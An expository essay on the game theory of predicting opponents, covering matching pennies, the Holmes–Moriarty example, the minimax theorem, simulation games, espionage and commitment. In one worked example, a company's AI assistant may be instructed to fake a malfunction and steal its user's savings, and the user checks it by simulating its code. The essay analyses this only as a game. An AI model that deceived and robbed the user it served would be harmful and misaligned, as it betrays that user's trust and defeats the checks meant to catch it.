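# Predicting an opponent: who gains, how the other side responds, and what it does to military competition

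## What it means for one side to predict the other

Predicting an opponent means forecasting what the other side in a contest will choose, and acting on the forecast before that choice is visible. A goalkeeper does this when he dives before the kicker strikes the ball, and a general does it when he sends his reserves to the road he expects the enemy to take. The subject belongs to decision theory and to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

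Forecasting an opponent differs from most other forecasting because the opponent can react. Siegfried (2006) writes in *A Beautiful Math*, a popular history of game theory, that molecules in a test tube behave the same way whether or not a chemist has predicted the reaction, but people who learn of a forecast about themselves may act differently, out of spite or for profit. The side with the forecast therefore may not come out ahead.

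### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the simplest game for studying the question. Two players each hide a coin under a hand, heads or tails up, and then uncover the coins at the same time. One player, the matcher, wins 1 from the other if the faces match and pays him 1 if they differ.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as consisting of players, a set of pure strategies for each player (heads and tails in matching pennies), and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each possible result. Matching pennies is a zero-sum game because whatever one player gains, the other loses. A player's best response is the choice that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. The matcher's best response to heads is heads, while her opponent's is tails.

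Whichever faces the two coins show, then, one player would have done better with the other face. An equilibrium (often "Nash equilibrium", after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only his or her own. The game therefore has no equilibrium in pure strategies, but it does have one in mixed strategies. A player with a mixed strategy chooses at random with fixed probabilities, and values the result by its expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If both players toss fair coins, each has an expected payoff of 0, and neither can improve on that, because heads and tails each win half the time against a fair coin. Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies.

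### What a forecast earns

Now give the matcher a forecast of her opponent's coin. Let q be its accuracy, the probability that the forecast matches the choice he then makes. She lays down whichever face she expects from him, so she wins 1 with probability q and loses 1 with probability 1 − q. Her expected payoff per round is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

She earns nothing at 50% accuracy, 0.2 a round at 60%, 0.5 a round at 75%, and the whole stake every round at 100%. Below 50% the formula gives a loss, but a predictor who knows that her forecasts are usually wrong can profit by assuming the opposite.

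The formula doesn't specify where the predictor's accuracy comes from. She might know her opponent's mixed strategy, meaning the probabilities with which he chooses, or she might know his action, meaning the face he has laid down this time.

Suppose he plays heads with probability 0.6, independently each round, and she knows this. Her best response is to play heads every time. She is right 60% of the time and earns an average of 0.2 a round, although she can't be sure what he will do in any particular round. If he tosses a fair coin instead, she earns nothing on average even if she knows he is doing so, because heads and tails are equally good replies. If she could see his coin before choosing, she would earn 1 every round, however he had chosen his side.

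Economists define the value of information as how much more a side can expect to earn by knowing the other's choice than by not knowing it. If the other side chooses by flipping a fair coin, knowing its action (how the coin landed) is worth the full stake, but knowing only its strategy (that it flips a coin) is worth nothing. "Perfect prediction" can mean either kind of knowledge, so it helps to ask which one a writer means.

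### Secrecy, repetition and mutual prediction

The matcher's winnings also depend on what the predicted side knows about the prediction. If he sees the forecast itself before he chooses, he plays the opposite face and she loses every round. If he knows only that she has been guessing right 60% of the time, he cannot do that, but he can start tossing a coin. If she cannot see how the coin falls, her accuracy drops to 50% and her average winnings to zero. So q depends on what both sides do, and she keeps winning an average of 0.2 a round only while he keeps up the habits that made him 60% predictable.

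Repetition helps both players, but it helps the predictor sooner. In a single round, 60% accuracy turns an even bet into a modest advantage. Over 100 rounds, the predictor can expect to win 20 more rounds than she loses, and each round adds to her record of her opponent's habits. His losses are evidence that he is being predicted, but they take a while to become convincing. Someone guessing blindly would still get 60 or more right out of 100 about 3% of the time, so a player who has lost 60 rounds has reason to suspect he is being predicted but can't yet be certain.

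Suppose now that both players forecast and act on their forecasts. The matcher plays the face she expects from her opponent, so her forecast is right exactly when the coins match. He plays the opposite of the face he expects from her, so his forecast is right exactly when the coins differ. In every round, then, one forecast is right and the other is wrong, so the two accuracies add to 100%. If she is right 60% of the time, he is right 40% of the time, and they cannot both be perfect predictors.

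### Holmes, Moriarty and the endless chain

The economist Oskar Morgenstern reached a version of this impossibility before he knew any game theory. In a 1928 book on economic forecasting, he discussed how a prediction affects the events it predicts. As Siegfried recounts, Morgenstern illustrated this with a Sherlock Holmes story, *The Final Problem*, in which Holmes flees London by train with Professor Moriarty in pursuit. If Moriarty expects Holmes to ride to the end of the line, Holmes should get off early. But Moriarty can anticipate this, Holmes can anticipate that Moriarty will, and so on without end.

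Morgenstern came back to the story in a 1935 paper, this time to attack the idea of perfect foresight, which economists had been using to explain how markets reach equilibrium. He thought the idea contradicted itself, according to *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017). The story suggests this because, if each man foresees everything the other will do, each also foresees the other's reaction to his own foresight, and neither ever arrives at a choice.

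Thinking harder does not end the chain of reasoning. Game theorists later formalized this reasoning by calling a strategy rationalizable if it is a best response to some reasonable belief about what the opponent will do. The belief is reasonable if the opponent's strategy would itself be a best response to some reasonable belief, and so on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that too many strategies usually meet this standard. In the railway story all of them do, because each man can make a reasonable argument for either station.

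After a lecture on these matters, the mathematician Eduard Čech told Morgenstern that a 1928 paper on parlour games by John von Neumann contained similar ideas. Morgenstern took a post at Princeton in 1938, largely in the hope of meeting von Neumann, and they published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. The book uses the Holmes and Moriarty example again, this time with numerical payoffs.

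### Being found out and finding out

Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, reproduces their version. Holmes is on the train to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. Moriarty has seen him leave and can hire a special train, and each man must pick a station without knowing the other's pick. If they meet on a platform, Holmes dies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave Moriarty these payoffs, with Holmes receiving the negative of each:

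| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty gets off at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

This is matching pennies with uneven stakes. Moriarty wants to choose the same station as Holmes, and he loses more by missing Holmes at Dover, where Holmes escapes, than at Canterbury, where Holmes is still in England.

To solve games of this sort, von Neumann and Morgenstern compared the real game, in which neither man knows the other's choice, with two auxiliary ones. In the minorant game, Moriarty moves first and Holmes learns his choice before replying. In the majorant game, Holmes moves first and Moriarty learns his choice before replying. The real game's value to Moriarty must lie between the values of these two games, because in a zero-sum game a player is never worse off for learning the opponent's move before making his own.

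In the minorant game, Holmes finds out Moriarty's choice before making his own. If Moriarty picks Dover, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and Moriarty receives 0. If Moriarty picks Canterbury, Holmes rides on and Moriarty receives −50. The best Moriarty can do is therefore 0. In the majorant game, Moriarty finds out Holmes's choice, follows him to either station and receives 100. This difference of 100 is why the men try so hard to outguess each other. The matcher in matching pennies faces the same difficulty, since she receives −1 if her opponent finds her out and +1 if she finds him out.

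Mixed strategies close the gap between the two games' values. Suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability x, and Holmes knows x but not which station the random draw selects. Moriarty expects 100x − 50(1 − x) if Holmes rides to Dover and 100(1 − x) if Holmes gets off at Canterbury. Moriarty maximizes the smaller of these by making them equal, at x = 0.6, where both are 40. He can therefore guarantee himself an expected 40 even if Holmes knows his odds. Holmes can likewise ride to Dover with probability 0.4, which gives Moriarty an expected 40 at either station, even if Moriarty knows those odds. The value of the minorant game rises from 0 to 40, and that of the majorant game falls from 100 to 40. In matching pennies, tossing a fair coin changes the two values from −1 and +1 to 0.

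Von Neumann proved that this works in every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many strategies, a result called the minimax theorem. The two auxiliary games then give the same number, which is called the value of the game. The French mathematician Émile Borel had found best strategies for some special cases in the early 1920s, but according to *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, he suspected that other games might have no value even with mixed strategies.

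Under the theorem, knowing an opponent's strategy gives no advantage if the opponent has chosen the right one. Moriarty could wire his 60/40 odds ahead to Holmes and lose nothing. But knowing the opponent's action still helps. If Moriarty has a spy on the train who can see where Holmes gets off, he receives 100, however well Holmes has mixed. Even an imperfect spy is useful. If the spy's reports are right 60% of the time, whichever station Holmes picks, and Holmes keeps to his odds, acting on the reports raises Moriarty's expected payoff from 40 to 52.

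Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves were a little careless about the difference between the odds and the result of a single draw. If both men use their optimal mixes, they meet with probability 0.48, and von Neumann and Morgenstern conclude in a footnote that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves Victoria Station. They also complain there that Conan Doyle's ending, in which Holmes watches from Canterbury as Moriarty's train goes by, is somewhat misleading because the odds favour Moriarty. Carter finds this extraordinary. He objects that a man cannot be 48% dead, and that they have confused what the players can expect beforehand with what happens once each has drawn a station. "As good as" could be a figure of speech, but Carter is clearly right about the ending, because Doyle's outcome has a probability of 36%, the highest of the four combinations of stations.

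The theorem's guarantee is also weaker than it may seem. In matching pennies, a fair coin averages exactly 0, even against an opponent who plays heads every time. In *The Purloined Letter*, Edgar Allan Poe describes a schoolboy who wins all the marbles in his school at "even and odd", a guessing game much like matching pennies. He judges how clever each opponent is, and from that whether the opponent will switch after the first round. Sakai, who reads the Holmes story as a variant of matching pennies, uses Poe's story to challenge von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach. The boy would have won nothing on average by tossing a coin. But a player who leaves the safe mix to exploit someone else's habits acquires habits of his own, so a cleverer boy could have taken the marbles back.

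Keeping a choice secret does not always help. In some zero-sum games the minorant and majorant games have the same value even without randomising. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three strategies for each player, in which the row player can guarantee 5 by playing the second row and the column player can hold him to 5 by playing the second column. Each can announce that choice in advance without losing anything by it. The minimax theorem does not apply outside zero-sum games, where a player may even gain from commitment, which means fixing a choice in advance and letting the other side know it.

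### Four answers

Writers have given four answers to the question of who gains from prediction. The first is that the predictor gains, because it can play the best response to the predicted move. The second is that the predicted side can gain, because the predictor will adapt to the choice it foresees, sometimes in ways that suit the predicted side. The third is that neither gains, because a side determined not to be predicted can always randomise or react to the forecast. The fourth is that the advantage goes to whoever controls the evidence, because every forecast rests on observations that the predicted side may be able to falsify.

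The right answer in a given contest depends on how predictable a side remains when it tries to be unpredictable. It also depends on what each side knows about the other's knowledge, such as whether Holmes knows of the spy and whether Moriarty knows that Holmes knows. Finally, it depends on how a side that expects to be predicted should choose, and decision theorists disagree about that even when all the facts are settled.

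## The case that prediction favours the predictor

In zero-sum games, foresight provably never hurts the side that has it, as long as that side learns the opponent's actual choice and not just the probability of each option.

### The simulation game

The theorem comes from Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. They had AI agents in mind, because anyone who has an agent's source code can run a copy and see what it does before dealing with the original. But their model covers any contest in which one side can spend resources to learn the other's choice.

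Take any two-player game and give one player, the predictor, an extra option called "simulate". If she takes it, she pays a cost c, learns which choice the other side has made, and plays her best response to that choice. The enlarged game is a simulation game. If he has chosen b, simulating gives her

(her payoff from the best response to b) − c,

and he gets whatever her best response leaves him. He pays no part of c. He knows that she can simulate, but either he doesn't know whether she has done so this time or he can't act on the knowledge.

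Simulation in this model is never wrong, and it reveals the action the opponent will take, including the result of any random draw. This is a strong assumption even for software, because a copy of a program that randomises will match the original only if both draw the same random numbers. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that whether the assumption makes sense depends on the setting.

### What a forecast is worth

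How much should the predictor be willing to pay? Kovařík and colleagues define the value of information of simulating as

VoI(π) = Σ π(b) · max u(a, b) − max Σ π(b) · u(a, b),

where each sum runs over his choices b and each maximum over her choices a. Here π is his strategy, π(b) is the probability that he chooses b, and u(a, b) is her payoff if she plays a against b.

In the first term, max u(a, b) is her payoff from her best response to b, and the sum averages this over everything he might choose. This is her expected payoff if she always sees his choice first. The second term reverses the order, averaging the payoff from each of her choices over everything he might do and then taking the highest average. This is the most she can expect if she knows the odds of each of his choices but not his actual choice.

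In matching pennies the first term is always 1. Against an opponent who flips a fair coin, the second term is 0, so simulating him is worth 1. If he plays heads 60% of the time, simulating him is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and if he always plays heads, it is worth nothing. The value falls because the formula assumes that she already knows his strategy, so simulation tells her only how his random choices turn out.

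The predictor's expected payoff from simulating equals what she could earn without it, plus the value of information, minus the cost c. She should therefore simulate if the value of information is above c, and not if it is below. If she simulates only some of the time in equilibrium, the value of information must equal c.

A forecast can be worth more than the whole stake. In another game from Kovařík and colleagues, called unfair guess-the-number, each player picks a whole number from 1 to N. If the numbers match, the hider pays the guesser 1. Otherwise, the guesser pays the hider 1. With N = 10 and no forecast, the hider picks at random and the guesser is right one time in ten, so her expected payoff is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 a round. With a perfect forecast she wins 1 every round. The forecast is therefore worth 1.8 a round to her, and she would pay anything less than that to simulate the hider.

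An imperfect forecast also helps her in this game, but it may not make her the winner. Her payoff at accuracy q is 2q − 1, as in matching pennies, so she needs 50% accuracy to break even, and blind guessing gives her only 10%. A forecast that is right 20% of the time, twice as often as chance, only cuts her loss from 0.8 to 0.6. Prediction favours the predictor here in that it leaves her better off than before, though she would still rather be the hider.

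### Why the predictor cannot lose by it

Let v be the value of a zero-sum game to the predictor, so that without simulation she expects v and her opponent expects −v. Kovařík and colleagues proved that in every equilibrium of the simulation game, however much payoff she gives up to simulate, she gets at least v and he gets at most −v.

She gets at least v because she can always decline to simulate and, by the minimax theorem, some mixed strategy in the original game guarantees her v. He can get at most −v. When she doesn't simulate, she plays a best response to his mixed strategy, which earns her at least v and so leaves him at most −v. When she does simulate, she plays her best reply to his actual choice, which in a zero-sum game is also the worst reply for him, so on average he does no better than if she had to use one reply against all his choices.

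Von Neumann and Morgenstern used their majorant game to show that learning the opponent's choice can't hurt a player in a zero-sum game. The newer theorem covers a predictor who must pay for this knowledge and an opponent who knows she might buy it and plans accordingly. Even with this planning, he can't raise his payoff above −v, where v is the value of the game to her without prediction.

The player being predicted can lose much more than the predictor gains. Suppose the matcher in matching pennies can simulate her opponent at a cost c between 0 and 1. In equilibrium she simulates every round. If he played heads so often that simulating wasn't worth the cost, she would play heads without simulating, and he would then do better with tails. So she nets 1 − c a round and he loses 1, with the difference spent on simulating. At c = 0.9, she gains only 0.1 a round. He would pay up to 1 a round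 to hide his coin from her, while she would pay only 0.1 to stop him.

When the stakes are uneven, the matcher doesn't simulate her opponent every time. Suppose a match on heads pays her 2 instead of 1, and the other payoffs stay the same. Without simulation, this game is worth 0.2 to her. If she always simulated, he would always play tails, to lose 1 instead of 2, but then she could play tails without simulating and save the cost. For any positive simulation cost c below 1.2, in equilibrium she simulates with probability 2/3 and otherwise plays tails, while he plays heads with probability c/3. If he plays tails, he always loses 1. If he plays heads, he loses 2 when she simulates and wins 1 when she doesn't, which also averages a loss of 1, so he has no reason to change.

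Her rate of two in three doesn't depend on c. If this cost falls, she simulates just as often, and he responds by playing heads less. Kovařík and colleagues show that this is typical. Apart from a finite number of threshold values of c where the equilibrium jumps, the predictor's strategy stays fixed as c changes, and only the predicted side's strategy moves. This is because her rate has to keep him indifferent between his choices, and c isn't part of his payoffs. An observer who counted simulations would therefore learn little about how far c had fallen.

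### Exploiting a habit

Most predictors can't see an opponent's choice in advance, so they rely on habits they have noticed in earlier play. Poker players do this, and so do some poker programs, where the technique is called opponent modelling. The program uses past hands to estimate how often an opponent bets, folds or bluffs in a given situation, then chooses its best response to that estimate.

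Suppose there is 1 chip in the pot on the last round of betting, and the opponent bets 1 more. The player holds a hand that beats any bluff but loses to any hand he would bet honestly. If she folds, she neither gains nor loses anything further. If she calls, she wins 2 chips when he is bluffing and loses 1 when he isn't. If a fraction f of his bets are bluffs, calling earns her

2f − (1 − f) = 3f − 1.

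At f = 1/3, calling and folding pay the same, so she can't exploit his bluffing. If he bluffs half the time, she can earn 0.5 chips a hand by always calling. But if he notices that she always calls, he can stop bluffing, and she will then lose 1 chip every time she calls.

Matching pennies has the same problem in a simpler form. Against a player who chooses heads 60% of the time, the matcher earns an average of 0.2 a round by always playing heads, but she will lose 1 a round if he catches on and switches to tails. Favouring heads less strongly reduces both amounts, but the possible loss is still five times the gain. If she plays heads 75% of the time, for example, she earns 0.1 a round and risks losing 0.5.

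A habit is evidence about his past choices, so if she acts on it, she is betting that it will continue. He may drop the habit, or he may have shown it on purpose. The zero-sum theorem doesn't cover that bet. Seeing the coin carries no such risk, because she is then replying to a choice he has already made.

### Limiting the risk

A player can limit the risk by allowing for the chance that her opponent will not follow the habit. In a restricted Nash response, a method that Johanson and colleagues developed for computer poker, she assumes that he follows the habit with probability p and is otherwise free to do whatever hurts her most. She then plays an equilibrium strategy of this modified game.

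Against the 60% heads player, playing heads every time is worth

0.2p − (1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above 5/6. If she is less than about 83% confident in her model, her restricted Nash response is to toss a fair coin and forget about the habit. If he plays heads 90% of the time, the habit is worth 0.8 a round, and she needs only about 56% confidence. In matching pennies the answer is always one extreme or the other. Poker has far more strategies, so raising p can take a player from equilibrium play to full exploitation in stages.

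Ganzfried and Sandholm's work on safe exploitation sets a stricter standard. The player must still expect at least the value of the game over the whole match, whatever her opponent does. She can still exploit him within this limit if she risks only what he has already given her through his mistakes.

Suppose he drops his coin and forfeits a round, so he loses 1. He would have averaged 0 against her fair coin, so his mistake gives her an extra 1. She can now play heads for one round without tossing. Even if he predicts this and plays tails, she loses only the 1 he gave her, and her expected total for the match is still at least 0.

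Money she has won by luck doesn't count as a gift. Suppose she tosses a coin in the first round and, if she wins, plays heads in the second. An opponent who knows this will play tails after losing the first round. She wins the first round half the time and then loses the second, so she expects to lose 0.5 over the two rounds.

By this standard she can't safely exploit the 60% heads player at all. Heads and tails do equally well against a fair coin, so his habit has given her nothing. Poker offers more room, since an opponent who folds an unbeatable hand throws money away whatever she is holding. But the restriction is still severe, because many habits a predictor would most like to exploit lose their owner nothing until someone exploits them.

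### Buying information that may be wrong

Spying falls between seeing the coin and studying the player, because the spy reports the actual choice but may be wrong. A spy who is right 60% of the time, whichever face the opponent plays, earns the matcher as much as she would earn against an opponent who habitually plays one face 60% of the time. But her opponent can't remove this advantage by changing how often he plays heads. He would have to hide the coin better or corrupt the spy.

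Solan and Yariv (2004), in *Games with espionage*, analysed games in which one player can buy noisy information about the other's decisions. They found that when each player has two choices, the spying player treats the information as certain, even though it is only probably correct.

The matcher can have good reason to ignore the spy. Suppose the opponent plays heads 80% of the time and the spy is right 60% of the time. When the spy reports tails, the chance that the coin shows tails is only 27%, so the matcher should still play heads. Since she would play heads whatever he reported, his reports have no value to her. With only two choices, the reports are useful only if she should follow every one of them, which here requires his accuracy to exceed 80%.

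Solan and Yariv also found that, outside degenerate cases, the cost of information determines whether the player buys any but not how much. The same is true in the uneven version of matching pennies, where the player simulates two times in three at any cost up to 1.2 and never above that. A price cut that doesn't cross a threshold may therefore change the observed side's behaviour but not the spy's.

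Over repeated rounds, using secret information also tends to reveal that one has it. In the model of Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), an eavesdropping spy must choose each period whether to act boldly, which exposes the spying, or to hold back. Each time the spy holds back, the other side becomes less suspicious and more likely to send truthful messages, which makes acting boldly more tempting the next time.

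A predictor can give up much of her gain by hiding her advantage. A matcher who secretly sees every coin could win 100 rounds out of 100, but her opponent would soon look for the mirror. If she limits herself to 60 wins, which he might still put down to luck, she nets 20 instead of 100. That is still more than the 0 she would expect without the mirror, so the result is consistent with the theorem. But the value of a perfect forecast in a single round overstates what a predictor can gain per round over many rounds.

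### Outside zero-sum games

The theorem requires the players' interests to be exactly opposed. In other games, the predictor's best reply may leave the predicted side better off too. In Fan, Jun and Wolfstetter's (2019) model of industrial espionage, when one firm spies on a rival's price and both know the relevant facts about each other, both firms benefit, though the spying firm benefits more.

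Noise removes the effect in their model. If the spying firm observes the price imperfectly, it ignores the signal, and the outcome is the same as without spying. Solan and Yariv's spy, by contrast, acts on a noisy signal. The value-of-information formula suggests why both results can be right. A noisy report is useful only when the other side's choice is uncertain. If the spying firm already expects one definite price from its rival, it will treat a report of any other price as an error.

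Highly accurate intelligence can also make the predictor less aggressive. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models a nation with imperfect intelligence about a rival that may be building a nuclear bomb. In this model, less accurate intelligence makes the nation more aggressive. If the rival has no bomb, both sides may be better off when the nation can see that. In repeated games, leaks may even promote cooperation (Matsui, 1989, *Information leakage forces cooperation*).

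The predictor's own guarantee also fails outside zero-sum games. In a zero-sum game, she can secure her expected equilibrium payoff against any opponent. In other games, she may expect more than she can secure because her opponent has his own reasons to act in a way that suits her. Those reasons may disappear if he learns that she can see his choice before making hers. She can decline to simulate him, but she can't convince him that she will decline. Kovařík and colleagues give examples in which the predictor ends up worse off even though simulation is free and optional.

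## The case that being predictable can pay

Outside zero-sum games, the predictor's best reply may also suit her opponent. If he knows that she will foresee his choice, he can work out her best reply to each of his options and choose the option that leads to the reply he likes most.

### Moving first

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described this advantage in 1934 for two firms deciding how much to produce. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, give a numerical example. The first firm can produce a moderate or large amount, and the second a moderate or small amount. If they decide at the same time, both produce moderate amounts and earn 6 each, because moderate output earns the first firm more whatever the second does. If the second firm instead sees the first build a large plant before deciding, its best response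 is to produce little, which leaves the first with 7 and the second with 2. The first firm therefore builds the large plant, and by moving first it earns 1 more while its rival earns 4 less.

Economists call the first firm a Stackelberg leader, the second a follower, and the leader's choice a commitment. A predicted side can be a leader even if both sides act at the same moment, because a predictor who foresees the other side's choice responds as if that side had already made it. Kovařík and colleagues show that the predictor would always simulate if someone paid her to, which would turn the simulation game into a Stackelberg game led by the predicted side.

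Thomas Schelling extended von Stackelberg's idea to military conflict in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). According to Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, he held that a commitment brings an advantage only if it is irreversible and the rival reliably learns of it. A rival who predicts accurately meets the second condition herself, because she learns what her opponent will do without his having to convince her.

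Being able to foresee her opponent's choice can hurt a player in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, nobody gains or loses, and if neither does, each loses 10. When neither can foresee the other's choice, the game has three equilibria. In one only she swerves, in another only he swerves, and in the third each drives straight with probability 10% and loses 0.1 on average. If she always foresees his choice, the only equilibrium left is the one in which he drives straight and she swerves, because she would rather lose 1 than 10.

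Kovařík and colleagues point out that a predictor may still gain in games of this general kind, depending on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached. Suppose a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different outings. Each gets 2 from going together to his or her own favourite, 1 from going together to the other's, and 0 from going alone. If they can't talk beforehand, they may end up choosing at random and averaging 2/3 each. If she can foresee where he will go, she follows him to his favourite, which gives her 1 and him 2. Both then do better than they would by choosing at random, though he gains more than she does.

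Leading can also be a disadvantage, as in matching pennies. But von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, found that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the equilibria of the simultaneous game. The follower then learns the leader's odds but not the result of the draw. However, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier show in *The Limits of Commitment* that a leader who can commit only to certain sets of actions may earn less than in any equilibrium of simultaneous play.

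### When the predictor would rather not know

A predictor's ability can harm her, as it does in a small game that Kovařík and colleagues call the commitment game. Each cell lists her payoff first.

| | He plays left | He plays right |
|---|---|---|
| She plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| She plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, he plays left, which gives him a higher payoff than right whatever she does. She can work this out, so she plays down, and the payoffs are (2, 1). Now suppose she sees his choice before she replies. If he plays left, she still plays down and he gets 1. If he plays right, her best response is up, and he gets 2. So he plays right, and the payoffs become (1, 2).

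When simulation is free, the game has both the old equilibrium and new ones in which he plays right and she simulates at least half the time. The old one is precarious because, if there is any chance that he will play right by mistake, she does better to simulate, and once he expects her to simulate, he prefers to play right.

A small cost of simulating makes the old equilibrium more secure, because it gives her a reason not to simulate, but it doesn't remove the new one. At any positive cost c below 2/3, there is an equilibrium in which she simulates half the time and he plays left with probability c/2. Her expected payoff there is 1 − c/2, whereas she could have had 2 if simulation were unavailable.

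Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that a follower in such cases is worse off because the leader knows the follower is informed. In their version of the two firms, suppose the first firm knows only the probability that the second will see its plant. If that probability is below 2/3, the first firm produces a moderate amount and the second earns 6. If it is above 3/4, the first firm builds large and the second earns 2. In both cases, the second firm earns the same whether or not it sees the plant. Between 2/3 and 3/4, the first firm randomises, and a rival that sees the plant earns 3.33 on average, against 2.67 for one that doesn't. The second firm therefore earns less when the first thinks it will probably look, but never because it has looked. A predictor in this position should hide her ability, while the side being predicted should want that ability to be widely known.

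### Buying trust

Both sides can gain from prediction when the predicted side wants to make a promise that nobody would otherwise have reason to believe. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this with a trust game. Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, and Alice and Bobble get $25,000 each. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and siphon off both her savings and the profit, in which case Alice loses $100,000 and Bobble gets $150,000. If Alice declines the offer, neither gains or loses anything.

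If Alice trusted the AI, Bobble would earn more by stealing, so she walks out and they make nothing. To rescue the deal, Bobble shares part of the AI's source code. Alice can now pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in isolation and learn whether it will cooperate. As in any simulation game, the AI can't react to the test.

If Alice checked every time, Bobble would always cooperate, and she would be wasting her $7,000. But if she stopped checking, Bobble would start to steal. So in equilibrium both sides randomise, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent.

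Let d be the probability that Bobble defects, meaning that it sends a dishonest AI. If Alice trusts without checking, she expects

25(1 − d) − 100d = 25 − 125d.

If she checks and then trusts only an honest AI, she expects

25(1 − d) − 7 = 18 − 25d.

The two are equal, at 16.25, when d = 0.07. Let s be the probability that Alice checks. Bobble gets 25 if it cooperates, whether or not she checks. If it defects, it gets 150 when she doesn't check and nothing when she does, which averages 150(1 − s). This equals 25 when s = 5/6.

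So Bobble defects 7% of the time, and Alice checks five times out of six. Compared with no deal, Alice gains an average of $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. Alice gets robbed only when Bobble defects and she hasn't checked, which happens about once in 86 dealings. Their combined gain is $8,750 less than the $50,000 they could share if Bobble were reliably honest and Alice never checked. The difference is made up of the programmer's fees and the profits they miss out on when Alice catches a dishonest AI and walks out.

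Simulation makes this outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. If Alice believes that Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, simulating Bobble isn't worth $7,000 to her. She walks out without running the simulation, so Bobble gains nothing by becoming more honest.

If the programmer's fee falls to $1,000, Alice still checks five times in six in the cooperative equilibrium, because her rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. The predictor's rate was unchanged in the uneven version of matching pennies too. Bobble responds to the lower fee by defecting only 1% of the time, which raises Alice's expected gain to $23,750. Bobble's expected gain is $25,000 at every fee up to $20,000, and above that fee this equilibrium disappears. Alice would check more often if Bobble had more to gain by stealing. For example, she would check nine times in ten if it could get away with $250,000 instead of $150,000.

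Kovařík and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They define a generalised trust game as one in which letting the predicted player commit to an action would make both players strictly better off than in any equilibrium. In such games, apart from some with tied payoffs, simulation always creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium without it, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

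### A secret worth keeping

The same ability can destroy cooperation that depends on a secret. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, one player invites another to join a startup. If he accepts, the business succeeds and each gets 100. He then puts his share in an account protected by a four-letter password, which she can try to guess. If she guesses correctly, she gets 200 and he gets −10. If she guesses wrong, she goes to jail and gets −999, while he gets 123.

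There are 456,976 possible passwords, so if he picks one at random she has no reason to guess, and the partnership works. But if she can cheaply simulate his choice, she would learn the password and take the money. He expects this and turns down her offer, so both get 0 instead of 100. Both would be better off if she couldn't predict him.

Bobble gains from exposure because Alice needs to know whether it will cheat her. By contrast, her partner's choice of password matters to the startup's founder only if she means to rob him. Some relationships involve both kinds of information, and Kovařík and colleagues show that it may then be best for simulation to be moderately difficult. In one of their games, one player gets a bad deal if simulation never happens and the other gets a bad deal if it always happens. Either can opt out, so both can gain only if simulation is feasible but takes some effort.

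### Does the advantage survive a small error?

A first mover's advantage depends on the follower's reaction to his move, and a follower who can't fully trust her observation of that move may not react. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the advantage.

*An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) sets out the game behind this claim. Its payoffs are those of the commitment game above, except that she gets 1 instead of 2 when he plays left and she plays down. If she sees his choice perfectly, he plays right, she plays up, and he gets 2. If she can't see it, he plays left, she plays down, and he gets 1. Now suppose she receives a free report of his choice that is wrong 1% of the time.

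If she is certain that he will play right, she will dismiss any report of left as an error and always play up. But then he can play left and get 3, so her certainty can't be justified. In the only equilibrium without randomising, he plays left and she plays down regardless of the report. He gets 1, the same as if she had seen nothing.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out mixed strategies. Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium whose outcome is close to that of perfect observation when the noise is small. With a 1% error rate, he plays right 99% of the time. When she receives a report of left, it is then equally likely that he really has played left and that the report is wrong. She is therefore willing to randomise, and plays down about 51% of the time after such a report. After a report of right,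 she always plays up. This is just enough punishment to make left no better for him than right, and he expects 1.99, almost all of the 2 he would get from a perfect observer. Even at a 10% error rate he expects 1.875.

Oechssler and Schlag studied which equilibrium people would reach, using several models of how populations of players might learn or imitate each other. The leader reliably kept his advantage in only one model, in which players continuously adjust towards the best response to what everyone else is currently doing. The other models could all end up at the outcome without commitment, and often did.

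Huck and Müller tested this with students at Humboldt University in Berlin, who played a similar game for money. With a 1% error rate, 13 of 20 leaders committed in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. At 10%, only 7 of 20 committed in the first round, but 14 did in the fifth. In a longer session at 10% noise, 3 of 11 leaders committed in the first round and 9 of 11 in the tenth. The followers mostly trusted the signal, ignoring it in only 16 of the 212 cases where it indicated that the leader had committed. The leaders learned that their choices would influence the followers and took advantage of it. Oddly, they did so less consistently when there was no noise, which Huck and Müller attribute partly to boredom.

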